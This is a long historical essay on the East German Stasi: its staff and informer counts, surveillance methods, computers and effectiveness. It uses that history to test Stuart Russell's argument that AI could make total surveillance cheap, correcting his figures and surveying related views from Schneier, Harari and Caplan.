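# The Stasi's labor-intensive surveillance and the argument that AI could make total surveillance cheap

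## The Stasi's staff, informers and methods

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was the secret police and intelligence service of East Germany from 1950 to 1990. East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, was founded in October 1949 in the Soviet occupation zone and had about 16 million inhabitants. The Socialist Unity Party (SED), which communists had formed in 1946 by absorbing the zone's Social Democrats, held power until the mass protests of 1989, which the Stasi failed to stop. The ministry called itself the "shield and sword of the party". The historian Helge Heidemeyer, in Daniela Münkel's reader *Staatssicherheit* (2015), considers the motto accurate because the Stasi existed to protect the party's rule, followed its general line and drew almost all its staff from party members. The Stasi investigated political crimes, ran its own remand prisons and spied abroad,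 but above all it collected information about East Germany's own people.

The Stasi's surveillance took a great many people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have argued that artificial intelligence could do much of the listening, reading and sorting that the Stasi needed people to do, and so remove a limit on how much a dictatorship can watch. How tight that limit was depends on how many people the Stasi used and what work they did.

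### How many people worked for the Stasi

When the regime collapsed in 1989, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees. Gary Bruce, a historian at the University of Waterloo, puts the number of informers at 173,000 in a chapter of Uwe Spiekermann's collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014). Together, the employees and informers made up about one in 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had about 7,000 employees before the war, for a population more than three times as large.

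Other accounts give 189,000 informers for the same year. The two numbers are compatible because 173,000 of the 189,000 worked for the *Abwehr*, the ministry's domestic side, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. Most of the remaining 16,000 belonged to foreign intelligence. The larger figure comes from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs and replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000 in 2008, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Müller-Enbergs stood by it in a 2010 talk in Berlin, where he said that there was one informer for every 89 inhabitants and that about 2 percent of the informers lived in the West, according to *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010), a write-up by the Gedenkbibliothek, a memorial library.

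Staff and informers came and went, so the totals for 1950 to 1989 are much higher. About 250,000 people worked full-time for the Stasi at some point. Bruce estimates that there were nearly 600,000 informers, while Müller-Enbergs estimates 620,000, about 12,000 of them West Germans.

In 2013 another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, challenged the informer count in the book *Stasi konkret*. In the late 1980s, Stasi analysts drew up yearly statistical overviews for Erich Mielke, the minister since 1957. Kowalczuk noticed that these left out two kinds of registered collaborator: people who kept rooms or addresses for secret meetings, and "societal collaborators for security", who were mostly office-holders publicly known to be loyal to the state. Kowalczuk suggested that historians should leave them out too, arguing that Stasi officers had often rented the meeting rooms themselves, so many of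 those files did not represent an additional person, and that many of the societal collaborators dealt with the Stasi much as any official would.

The Stasi Records Agency (BStU), which had been using Müller-Enbergs's total, tested the objection on the files and published the results in *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 872 files on meeting places in Berlin and Schwerin, 502 were usable. In 245 of these, or 49 percent, there was no civilian collaborator, which is close to what Kowalczuk had said. However, the Stasi's own statistics for December 1988 list 25,730 meeting places with a collaborator and 6,503, or about 20 percent of the total, without one. A 1983 rule had required officers to record the two types separately. The agency suspected that its sample was skewed, because in the autumn of 1989 these files were still in officers' cabinets, where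 it was easy to destroy the ones that concerned real people.

The agency kept its total but warned that the statistics count files, and that at any given time many of those files had no real activity behind them. Roger Engelmann of the agency wrote that anyone who has worked with the files knows of informer files that lay untouched in steel cabinets for long periods. The figure of 189,000 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of registered informers who were active in 1989.

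### Kinds of collaborator

The Stasi called a registered secret helper an *inoffizieller Mitarbeiter* (IM), or unofficial collaborator. Bernd Florath, also in Münkel's reader, breaks down the domestic network of the late 1980s by task.

| Category | Approximate number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| IMS | over 90,000 | Keeping watch on an assigned area, usually the informer's own workplace |
| GMS (societal collaborators) | over 33,000 | Reporting in general terms, often from a position of authority |
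| IMK | 30,000 files | Lending rooms, telephones or postal addresses |
| IME | 7,000 | Expert opinions and special assignments |
| FIM | 4,500 | Directing other informers |
| IMB | under 4,000 | Entering groups that the Stasi regarded as hostile |

Without the IMK and GMS, the domestic total drops from 173,000 to somewhat over 105,000. The informers who later became best known to the public were mostly IMB, who spent years inside opposition groups, reporting on them and trying to split or paralyze them. The IMB made up about 2 percent of the network.

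Bruce adds the IMK and GMS together, gets 63,300 people and concludes that roughly 40 percent of the informers (more exactly, 37 percent) were not direct agents of repression as classic informers were. The BStU's samples suggest that this is slightly too high. Of the 257 files in which a civilian had actually lent a room, 71 also contained reports, and 33 of those had information about individuals. Of the 144 societal collaborators in the district of Nordhausen, 51 had reported only on matters at work and 13 had left no reports, but 43 had also passed on information from their free time.

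These counts leave out contact persons, such as factory managers, school principals, landlords and hospital directors, who gave the Stasi information without being registered as informers. Some former officers told Bruce that contact persons had been more useful than registered informers. They certainly took less effort, since an officer could wait for a principal's tip instead of spending months grooming an informer. In the district of Perleberg in the late 1980s, at least 40 percent of monitoring operations began with tips from contact persons or with intercepted mail. Bruce does not separate the two, so the share due to contact persons alone must be lower. In 1955, after the Stasi had doubled its number of informers in response to the uprising of June 1953, anonymous tips still set off 30 to 50 percent of its major operations.

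### From the first approach to the case file

Before approaching a potential informer, an officer secretly investigated the person's character, interests and acquaintances, usually with the help of other informers. Those who agreed to inform wrote out a pledge by hand and chose a cover name. Historians disagree about how much pressure officers used. Florath argues that outright blackmail was the exception, because informers who worked under duress proved unreliable, and that the Stasi preferred people who believed in the cause. In the Stasi's guidelines, Mielke repeatedly warned against coercion, which Bruce takes as a sign that officers kept using it. The district files contain examples of such pressure. One informer, a teacher, asked to be released because spying on people went against his Christian faith. The officer asked him whether he liked his job, and the teacher continued to inform.

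The officer and informer then met at intervals, mostly in one of the borrowed flats, and the meetings produced reports. To find out whether the ministry already had information on a person named in a report, the officer sent the name to Department XII, the central registry. For most of the Stasi's history, clerks there searched paper card indexes by hand. If the person still seemed suspect, the officer could open a check on them or a full "operational case", and could assign informers to it.

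The Stasi also added information from intercepted mail to the same files. According to Stasi-Mediathek, full-time Stasi employees in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, where they filtered all letters according to set instructions. They could examine only a selection closely, which included all international mail, letters to and from East Berlin and the regional capitals, and letters from postboxes along the transit routes.

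Intercepting calls and bugging rooms required still more staff. Main Department III, which covered cross-border telephone calls and radio traffic, had over 2,300 employees in 1989 and another 600 in the regions, and used some 270 listening posts along the border and around West Berlin, according to Arno Polzin in Münkel's reader. Department 26 tapped calls inside East Germany and bugged rooms. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, at the start of the 1980s this department took on so much work against western targets that it lacked the people and equipment for the domestic surveillance that other Stasi units ordered. In 1983 the ministry gave the western work to Main Department III and restricted Department 26 to telephone lines within the country.

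Bugging a private flat took a lot of labor. Angela Schmole's study *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* opens with five Stasi men coming to Oderberger Strasse in East Berlin on April 1, 1983, to prepare one apartment. The Stasi usually broke in, or recruited a neighbor and drilled through the wall. A radio or a running tap could still make the recording useless, according to Stasi-Mediathek, and people who suspected a bug knew this.

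The Stasi's handling of completed cases changed over time. In the 1950s and 1960s, a suspicion that officers considered proven generally led to arrest and trial. In the 1970s, as East Germany sought international recognition, joined the United Nations and signed the Helsinki accords, with their human rights commitments, trials of dissidents became embarrassing. The Stasi continued to prosecute people who wanted to leave the country. Of the 2,572 people tried in 1988 after Stasi investigations, 1,173 were convicted of illegal border crossing. Against the political opposition, it increasingly used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition" or "corrosion"), the covert disruption of a target's career and relationships, which the writer Jürgen Fuchs called a quiet form of terror. The Stasi's directive on *Zersetzung* recommended systematically ruining a person's reputation and arranging failures at work and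 in social life to destroy their self-confidence.

*Zersetzung* was labor-intensive. An officer had to learn enough about someone's life to find its weak points, and then needed people close to the target who could exploit them. Heidemeyer, in Münkel's reader, links the faster growth of the Stasi's staff in these years to such preventive, covert work.

### One district: Perleberg

Perleberg, a rural district in north-western East Germany, had some 90,000 inhabitants and about 624 informers in 1988. Its Stasi office employed 53 people. Bruce puts the number of operational officers, who recruited and ran the informers, at 24 in one passage and 18 in another. The figure of 24 is better for calculations because it comes with a breakdown of the whole office, in which the other 29 employees were mainly clerks and guards.

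In 1987 the officers held 2,787 meetings with informers. With 24 officers, that is 116 meetings each, or a little over two a week. With 18, it would be 155, or three a week. The informers wrote more than 5,000 reports that year, one for every 18 inhabitants and about 208 for each officer to read. The average informer met an officer four or five times a year and produced eight reports.

These numbers are modest for one of the most heavily policed societies in history. An officer in Perleberg handled about 26 informers and was responsible for 3,750 residents. Each additional informer meant more meetings to attend and more paperwork to read, so a larger network did not reduce the officers' work. The figures probably also make the system look more effective than it was, because promotions and bonuses depended partly on recruitment and the number of meetings. Bruce describes the result as a numbers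 game in which the Stasi equated more reports with more security.

Perleberg's office was not unusually small. In the same collection as Bruce, Jens Gieseke counts more than 200 district offices in 1989, with an average staff of nearly 50. Together they employed around 10,000 people, a ninth of the Stasi's staff, but ran more than half of all informers. The rest of the staff worked in the regional administrations and the central ministry, where the bureaucracy had grown much faster. District officers did not spread their attention evenly over the population. In Halberstadt, on the West German border, a large share of them worked on preventing escapes.

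### What the Stasi's computers did

To cope with all this paper, the Stasi bought three Siemens mainframe computers from West Germany in 1969, using a cover story and hard currency worth about 23 million West German marks. Rüdiger Bergien's *»Big Data« als Vision* (2017), which compares the Stasi with the West German federal police, traces what became of the computers.

The Stasi's computers stored names, journeys and references to files. One database held the main details from the central index of persons, and by the 1980s it had largely replaced the paper cards in routine checks. Others recorded all travel between the two German states from 1976 on and catalogued the foreign intelligence branch's reports. A project called "Fahndung West" reconstructed parts of the West German police's wanted lists from intercepted police radio and generated about 100,000 leads a year in the late 1980s.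 The most ambitious system, the Central Persons Database, went into service in 1982. Its designers wanted it to show users connections they had not thought to look for.

Computers made it much faster to look people up. Department XII handled 2.2 million name checks in 1968 and 14.6 million in 1988, and the time for a check fell from four or five weeks to a few days. Bergien judges that the Stasi processed considerably more information per employee, even as its staff grew, so in that sense the computers saved labor.

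Computers did not reduce the number of people the Stasi needed. The central computing department grew from 100 employees in 1969 to nearly 400 in 1980, and by the mid-1980s another 600 to 800 people elsewhere at headquarters worked mainly on data processing. Together they made up 15 to 20 percent of the headquarters staff. Data-entry clerks were so hard to find that the Stasi made them second lieutenants so it could pay them 50 percent more than the rest of the state did. Staff used the time saved on each search to run more searches, which produced leads that somebody had to follow up. People also still had to listen to recordings and decide whether a remark in a letter was dangerous before typing in the result, because none of the systems that Bergien describes could do either.

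Stasi officers often did not enter their information into the Central Persons Database. Only a small group of users had access to it, so officers who contributed got little in return, and departments kept trying to build small databases of their own instead. In 1983 the head of the computing section complained that a shortage of trained searchers was limiting the database's usefulness to an unacceptable degree. Until the late 1980s, district offices like Perleberg sent their name queries by courier to the regional administration, and another courier took them from there to Berlin. In the summer of 1987, a computing officer in one of the main departments still had to tell colleagues that they were required to enter their information.

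## How effective the Stasi was, according to historians

The Stasi was good at finding opponents and fairly good at disrupting their groups. It was much worse at giving the leadership an accurate account of the country, and in the autumn of 1989 it could not keep the SED in power. Historians who call it effective and those who call it a failure are often judging it on different tasks. In *The History of the Stasi* (2014), Jens Gieseke rejects as simplifications the popular views that the Stasi controlled virtually everything and that it hardly mattered to ordinary people's lives.

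### Finding opponents and disrupting their groups

The best evidence for how much the Stasi knew is its own report of June 1, 1989, five months before the Berlin Wall opened. Its analysts counted about 160 opposition groups and sorted them by type, including 35 peace circles, 39 ecological groups and 10 human rights groups. (They put the total for church-based groups below 150, but their counts by type add up to 156, so some groups were probably counted twice.) They estimated that the groups had 2,500 members, including people who only attended events. About 600 sat on steering committees, and around 60 formed what the Stasi called the hard core. The report names 11 of the 60, among them the pastor Rainer Eppelmann and the painter Bärbel Bohley, who both helped found new opposition organizations that autumn.

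The 2,500 activists were about one in 6,400 of East Germany's 16 million people. The Stasi had enough people to watch this organized opposition, since its nearly 4,000 IMB, the informers it used inside hostile groups, amounted to more than one for each activist.

Some of these informers became leading politicians. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents and conscientious objectors, had been an informer since 1964. In 1988, while some of his clients were in pretrial detention, he met his case officer almost every night and passed on what they had told him in confidence. Schnur went on to lead Democratic Awakening, one of the new parties of 1989, and resigned days before the free election of March 1990, when his file came to light. Ibrahim Böhme, the Social Democrats' leading candidate in the same election, also turned out to be a longtime informer. The Stasi was remarkably successful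 at infiltrating both parties, but this did not stop either from helping to end SED rule.

The organized opposition stayed small for decades. In Spiekermann's collection, Gieseke cites research by Renate Hürtgen showing that strikes and collective petitions, still common in the early 1950s, had almost died out by the 1970s and 1980s because the state kept treating them as crimes. Fear also discouraged opposition. Konrad Jarausch, in the same volume, argues that secrecy made the Stasi intimidating far beyond its capacities. Popplewell, in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (1992), recalls that students at a Czechoslovak university in 1989 believed that one in five of them worked for the secret police. Popplewell thought it didn't matter whether they were right, because the belief restricted what people said as much as real informers would have.

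It is harder to say how much of the quiet the Stasi caused. From 1961 on, 70 to 80 percent of arrests involved people who had tried to leave the country, which suggests that many discontented people tried to leave rather than organize. The Stasi also found it easier to disrupt groups than to eliminate them. According to the June report, more than half of the groups dated from before 1985, and efforts to reduce their number had failed because a new group formed for every one that dissolved. In 1988 alone, 8 new peace circles and 8 new ecological groups appeared.

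Small communities could also keep secrets from the Stasi. In the 1960s it tried for years to find out who was painting hostile graffiti in the northern village of Dabel, where one slogan appeared on the wall of the local policeman's house. Its officers were sure the villagers knew. Nobody told them, although the historian Jan Palmowski has since identified 46 informers among the inhabitants.

### What the leadership learned

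District and regional offices sent the party regular reports, often daily, on the mood in factories, the activities of dissidents and the churches, and shortages in the shops. The quality of these reports depended on who supplied the information, and it suffered because the Stasi rewarded officers for the number of their meetings, which did not show whether they had learned anything. When Lothar Schrader was up for promotion to deputy head of the district of Gransee, near Perleberg, his superiors noted with approval that his average number of meetings was the highest in the area.

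Officers under pressure to recruit also turned to the easiest candidates. About half of all informers came from the SED, to which only one adult in five belonged, and in some regions the share reached 73 percent. The Stasi's leaders complained that people generally knew who was in the party, so these informers were badly placed to hear what the public thought. Gary Bruce attributes the practice to laziness or pressure from above. Gieseke also sees a purpose in it, because many of these informers were officials, soldiers or police, and watching them helped keep the ruling class in line. The party's large share of the network is therefore a clear failure only if the informers were meant to find out what ordinary people thought.

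More information was lost as reports moved up the ministry. Popplewell quotes a former member of the ministry's central evaluation group, who said that the districts compiled the reports and the regional administrations condensed them again, so Berlin no longer received the original information. On August 31, 1989, as thousands of East Germans were fleeing through Hungary, Mielke asked his regional chiefs about the situation. One after another, they told him that everything was under control. The chief from Gera added that even loyal people were starting to have doubts. When Mielke asked him whether another uprising like that of June 17, 1953, would break out the next day, the chief immediately backed down and said it would not, because that was what the Stasi was there for. After that, only the Leipzig chief spoke of growing protest.

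Ideology distorted the reports further. The analysts who carefully counted the opposition in June 1989 blamed it on Western governments, diplomats and journalists, and named the correspondents they held responsible. This thinking dated from the late 1950s, when Mielke made "ideological subversion" one of the Stasi's main targets. This allowed officers to treat even cautious criticism as enemy activity. Jarausch argues that the Stasi therefore mistook dissenters such as Robert Havemann and Rudolf Bahro, who wanted to make socialism democratic, for agents of foreign subversion. In Popplewell's view, the Stasi's distorted picture of society encouraged the party to resist reform. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed that presenting the party's policies more vigorously would calm people.

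Jarausch puts more of the blame on the SED leaders who read the reports, because they refused to believe that the population was becoming restive. There is evidence for this too. Former officers said that they had reported shortages for years, although after 1989 they had good reason to shift the blame to the party. A Stasi report of September 11, 1989, warned that the mood among large parts of the workforce was alarmingly bad. The reports were evidently better on facts than on causes, and leaders who believed that Western agents had created the opposition had little reason to change their own policies.

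### Did it collect more than it could process?

The volume of Stasi files, the usual evidence for information overload, shows how much the Stasi stored but not that it failed to use it. Gieseke puts the surviving files at 111 miles, after Stasi staff had destroyed or removed perhaps a quarter of the total. In Perleberg, informers' reports came to between four and six a week per operational officer, depending on which of Bruce's two staff figures is right, which is few enough for one person to read. The mail figures also show a limit on collection rather than on processing. According to a news agency report that Popplewell cites, the Stasi opened 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted in the city of Erfurt on an average day.

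There is better evidence of overload at headquarters, where the central database never had enough trained searchers. Christian Booß, a historian who worked on the Stasi's archive, wrote a book about the agency's information processing, *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia", 2021). According to the publisher's summary at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, the Stasi did not want to know everything, and from the 1960s on its specialists worked to make collection and analysis more selective. It focused more on the state, the economy and military defense than on opponents.

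The Stasi was overloaded in places, but this does not explain the regime's collapse in 1989. By June of that year, its analysts had compiled a few pages listing the opposition groups, their numbers and many of their members' names.

### Why the Stasi did not save the SED in 1989

The political scientist Walter Süß, in *Von der Ohnmacht des Volkes zur Resignation der Mächtigen* (2004), compares the uprising of June 17, 1953, with the revolution of 1989. In 1953, strikes over higher work quotas turned within hours into an uprising against the SED, and Soviet tanks put it down. The security apparatus was still being built and was weak inside the factories. By 1989 the army, the Interior Ministry and the Stasi together had about 400,000 full-time personnel. The party's factory militias had another 200,000 members, and some 400,000 Soviet troops were stationed in the country. The regime fell that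 year despite having far greater means at its disposal than when it survived the 1953 uprising.

Süß argues that the leadership had less freedom to use force than in 1953, for several reasons:

- Open repression would have isolated East Germany within its own bloc, where probably only Romania would have welcomed it.
- East Germany had signed international human rights commitments and now had diplomatic relations to protect.
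- It owed the West about 14 billion dollars net, much of it at short notice, and could not expect Moscow to make up for sanctions.
- The leaders feared that violence would drive the quiet majority, and even their own supporters, to the other side.

The last fear proved justified in early October, when police violence in Dresden and Berlin brought more people onto the streets in sympathy. Soviet leaders did not intend to crush an uprising as they had in 1953. Months earlier, Soviet advisers had agreed that the Soviet army should not put down uprisings in Eastern Europe, because doing so would wreck Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and his opening to the West.

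The people in charge had also stopped believing that they would win. Süß illustrates this with Friedrich Dickel, a senior police officer in 1953 and interior minister in 1989. On the eve of the 1953 uprising, Dickel told a group of cadets that one day they would stand on the Mississippi. On October 21, 1989, he told his regional police chiefs that he would like nothing better than to beat up the demonstrators. He said that shooting and sending in tanks would be simple, but that after 40 years of East Germany the situation was too complicated for that.

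Bad intelligence even helped the protesters. Dickel described the opposition as a disciplined secret organization that had a unified strategy and was apparently starting to arm itself, and he concluded that the police must not let it provoke them. The leadership was also watching for whole factories to go on strike, as in 1953, and was slow to notice that workers were joining the marches as individuals.

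The Stasi obeyed the party throughout and held back only when the party's line changed. In early October its officers and the police were still beating demonstrators and detaining thousands of people. Then Egon Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as party leader and announced that every problem had a political solution, and Mielke told his staff that all their measures had to conform to the party's line. In his chapter for Spiekermann's collection, Süß calls this obedience "discipline to the point of demise". By then the Stasi's generals no longer thought repression alone could end the crisis, and they were waiting for a political initiative that never came. On December 4, citizens occupied dozens of Stasi offices, and no officer fired on them.

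Another study based on the Stasi's archives, *The Stasi and the Peaceful Revolution of the German Democratic Republic*, likewise attributes the collapse more to the regime's inability to react than to a powerful opposition. Violence remained a serious option until the autumn, but the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, no longer considered it legitimate when it had to decide. Süß gives the demonstrators more credit, because their strict non-violence gave the state no excuse for bloodshed. In both accounts, the decisive failure was political and had little to do with the quality of the Stasi's surveillance.

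The Stasi counted 2,500 activists in June, but on October 23, 300,000 people marched in Leipzig alone. Most of them had not belonged to any group, and the Stasi could not have listed them as opponents because they had not openly opposed anything until that autumn.

The Stasi's effectiveness in the decades before 1989 is harder to judge. East Germany was stable from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the Stasi surely contributed to that. But the SED also relied on the Wall and the Soviet army throughout that period, so its survival is weak evidence that surveillance was effective on its own.

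### What more watchers could have changed

Some of the Stasi's failures came from a shortage of labor. With more staff, it could have opened more of Erfurt's mail, taken on the domestic wiretaps that Department 26 had to turn down, and searched its database faster. More informers might have identified the painter in Dabel, but the villagers might have kept quiet around them too.

More watchers would have done little to correct the distorted reports. If officers are promoted for holding meetings, hiring more officers leads to more meetings, not more accurate reports. New informers from the party would have been no better able than the old ones to learn what the public thought, and analysts would still have blamed dissent on Western journalists. To be more effective, the Stasi would have needed different incentives and the freedom to report that the party's own policies were the problem. As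 the party's secret police, it could hardly have had that freedom.

No number of watchers could have paid off the foreign debt, brought back Soviet backing or restored the leaders' faith in their cause. At most, more watchers could have given an earlier and clearer warning, which would have helped only if the leaders had been willing to act on it.

### The Gestapo comparison

Gieseke asks whether the Stasi's enormous size was a sign of the East German system's strength or its weakness. Those who see it as a sign of weakness often compare the Stasi with the Gestapo, whose prewar staff of about 7,000 amounted to fewer than one employee for every 6,800 inhabitants. The Stasi had one for every 176, roughly 40 times as many per person.

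The common explanation, which draws on the historian Robert Gellately's work, is that Germans under the Nazis denounced one another voluntarily, while the Stasi had to recruit its informers. Bruce thinks this contrast is too sharp. Most people in Nazi Germany never denounced anyone, and East Germans also sent in tips, which started many of the Stasi's major operations in the mid-1950s. False tips could waste a lot of work. A 70-year-old man in Gransee reported his cleaning lady as a Western spy, and the Stasi investigated for a year before it found that he wanted revenge because she had rejected his advances.

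Denunciation cannot explain most of the gap between the Stasi and the Gestapo, because the ratio of 40 to 1 counts only paid employees, not unpaid informers. At most, willing denouncers would have made the officers who recruited and ran informers unnecessary, and in Perleberg these were fewer than half of the staff. Much of the rest of the gap comes from the Stasi's large central bureaucracy and its wider range of tasks, such as foreign espionage and monitoring the economy. The Stasi's district offices alone had 10,000 employees, or one for every 1,600 inhabitants. That is still more than four times the Gestapo's density, even though the Gestapo's figure includes its headquarters. A lack of volunteers and the Stasi's preference for slow, covert disruption over arrest may each account for part of this smaller gap.

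Bruce nevertheless concludes that the SED, unlike the Nazis, could never have depended on the population's voluntary support. Jarausch similarly sees the Stasi as making up for the regime's lack of popularity. Gieseke argues that the Stasi was strong at physically protecting the system, but that its expansion became "ballast". Its officers interfered in factories and acted against engineers who had private contacts in the West, which held back innovation the economy needed. In the 1980s it tried to monitor more and more while pursuing some kinds of nonconformity less vigorously. Gieseke reads its growth in those years as a substitute for ambitions the party was giving up. On this evidence, the Stasi's size was mainly a sign of weakness, although it helped give the SED a long period of quiet.

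### The damage to society

In *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied how heavy spying affected counties. They measured surveillance by the number of informers per capita in each county in the 1980s. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled, so the economists compared counties on either side of regional borders, where conditions were similar but the density of informers could change abruptly.

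The published version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), combines these border comparisons with an instrumental variable, a statistical method used here to isolate differences in informer density that came from how the Stasi was organized rather than from local conditions. Counties with more informers had persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, as well as lower incomes. In the 2015 version, which used a second method to account for fixed differences between counties, a higher density of informers led to less self-employment, fewer patents per head, higher unemployment and greater population loss through the 1990s and 2000s.

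These results measure the harm informers did, not how much control the Stasi had. Informers could destroy trust in a county even if their reports never helped the Stasi catch anyone.

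## The argument that AI removes the need for human watchers

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2019) opens a chapter on the misuses of AI with a short passage titled "The automated Stasi". Russell writes that the Stasi kept files on most East German households and was ruthlessly effective against dissidents, but that this control required a great many people. By some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants, and the paper records ran to twenty billion pages. He adds that the Stasi began to receive more information than any human organization could process.

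Russell argues that AI removes the need for human watchers. Intelligence agencies had long used software that recognized voices and picked out key words. By 2019, newer systems could increasingly follow the content of speech, text and video. If a state used these systems to control its citizens, Russell writes, it would be "as if every citizen had their own personal Stasi operative" on duty 24 hours a day. He sees something similar developing in freer countries, where companies hold records of people's purchases, locations, calls and faces that software can combine.

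Russell then explains how someone could use this information to change what people do. One crude method is automated blackmail. Software that reads a person's messages can spot misconduct, write to the person and demand money, or obedience if the aim is political. It can learn from the payments which approaches work, using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. When Russell suggested this possibility to a security expert in early 2015, the expert laughed and said it was already happening.

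A subtler way is to tailor propaganda to what each person reads and already believes. Software can track whether someone opened a message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and adjust the next message accordingly. A government could also attach rewards and punishments directly to behavior, in effect training its citizens the way engineers train a learning algorithm.

Russell objects that such a system of rewards, with its constant monitoring and coercion, could produce outward harmony and inner misery. He also argues that kindness would lose its meaning if it earned points, so that visiting a sick friend became like stopping at a red light. People would learn to maximize the official score instead of behaving well, as universities have learned to do with their rankings. And a single score can't reflect the different ways people contribute to a society. Most of these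 objections concern whether such a system is desirable, but the one about maximizing scores is also a reason to doubt that it would work. The Stasi had this problem with its own officers, who held more meetings because meetings helped them get promoted.

Russell does not set the argument out step by step, but it rests on three premises:

1. Labor was what limited surveillance.
2. AI can do that labor cheaply.
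3. A state that can watch everyone can control everyone.

Russell argues for the claims about labor and AI, but he mostly assumes that watching brings control, although blackmail, propaganda and rewards could link the two. The claim about labor can be tested most directly against the Stasi's history. Russell supports it with two numbers, both far too high.

### Russell's figures

Russell gives no separate source for the figure of a quarter, but in an endnote a few lines earlier he recommends Wikipedia's article on the Stasi for references on its workforce. The figure may go back to the journalist John Koehler, who included part-time helpers in his book *Stasi* (1999) to get one informer for every 6.5 citizens. In a country of 16 million, that would be almost 2.5 million people. Koehler also reported a former Stasi colonel's guess that occasional informants could bring the total to 2 million.

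The archival count of informers for 1989 is at most 189,000. If about 10 million East Germans were of working age, less than 2 percent of them were informers, while Russell's figure implies 2.5 million, which is at least 13 times too high. Even the total for all four decades, 620,000, is only a quarter of that. Including contact persons would raise the count, but there would have to be more than two million of them to reach Russell's figure.

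About one adult in 50 had a connection with the Stasi, according to reviews of Timothy Garton Ash's *The File* (1997) in The Wilson Quarterly (*Spycraft and Soulcraft*) and The New York Review of Books. In the book, Garton Ash, a historian, writes about reading his own Stasi file.

Russell's source for the files is Murphy (2012), *God's Jury*, a history of the Inquisition and its influence on the modern world. The archive's own measurements do not support twenty billion pages. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, reports 111 kilometers of documents in *Stasi Records Archive*. In *Each file reveals an individual fate* (2013), Roland Jahn, then head of the Stasi Records Agency, estimated that a meter of shelf holds about 10,000 sheets. That makes 1.1 billion sheets, or 2.2 billion pages if the Stasi filled both sides of every sheet.

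Jahn also lists 47 kilometers of filmed documents. Counting these as paper, and allowing for the quarter of the files that Stasi staff may have destroyed or removed, gives about 4 billion pages, a fifth of Russell's figure. Other accounts put the shelves at greater lengths, such as 111 miles (Gieseke) and 125 miles (The Wilson Quarterly). At Jahn's rate, 125 miles would hold almost exactly two billion sheets, so Russell's twenty billion may contain an extra zero, though this is a guess.

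It is also doubtful that the Stasi had files on most households. In *The Lives of Others*, an article on the archive, Jedlitschka (2012) puts the card index at six million people, about a million of them West Germans. The other five million equal less than a third of East Germany's population in 1989, so they could have come from most of its households only if few of them lived together.

The amount of paper also doesn't show that the work had outgrown any human organization. Divided equally among the 250,000 people who worked full-time for the Stasi over the years, the surviving paper comes to about 4,400 sheets each for an entire career. However, according to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, only 51 of the 111 kilometers of files came from the Stasi's own archive, and the other 60 came unsorted from employees' offices in 1990. Much of what the ministry had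 on paper was therefore probably hard for anyone but the responsible officer to find.

The argument still holds after these corrections, and in one respect they strengthen it. The informers in Perleberg wrote one report a year for every 18 inhabitants, so most people there can have appeared in reports only occasionally. If a quarter of adults had been informers, East Germany would already have been close to total surveillance, and AI would only make the same thing cheaper. But a state that used AI to watch everyone continuously would be doing something the Stasi never did, so the Stasi's record cannot show how much control that state would gain.

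### What it would take to watch everyone

No state could have employed enough people to watch every citizen constantly. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person without a break takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Watching all 16 million East Germans would have taken about 67 million watchers. If all 91,015 Stasi employees had done nothing but watch people, they could have watched each inhabitant for less than 14 minutes a week.

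If nobody needs watching during eight hours of sleep, and one watcher can follow ten people at once on screens, the number of watchers needed falls to about 4.5 million, which is still 49 times the Stasi's staff. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes a 12-hour day for Stasi officers that began at 7:15 and often continued after dinner with checks on informants. Even if every watcher worked five such days a week, the task would have taken 3 million people.

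### Other versions of the argument

In a 2023 essay for Slate, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished mass surveillance from mass spying. Computers had long made surveillance cheap by recording who called whom and where each phone was, but spying still required a person to listen to what people said. The Stasi's computers had helped only with surveillance in this sense. Schneier argued that AI would remove the need for a human listener by summarizing conversations.

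In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar point about communist Romania, whose secret police had too few agents to follow everyone and too few analysts to read everything they collected. He adds that AI could be dangerous for dictators too, because a ruler who depends on it for information and decisions may end up under its control.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of surveillance at scale, a claim they take from earlier research. Their study compares how six AI systems, in countries from the United States to China, came about and how governments oversee them, but it does not measure how much labor the systems save.

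In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the totalitarian governments of Russia, Germany and China needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that the rest served mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. In highlights from the chapter, published as Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives after Mao died, so both changes followed a leader's death rather than a shortage of watchers.

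Besides better surveillance, Caplan worries about technologies such as behavioral engineering and longer lives for leaders, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. He also doubts that real secret police are as competent as fictional ones. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he agrees with a reader that the Thought Police in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are implausibly efficient.

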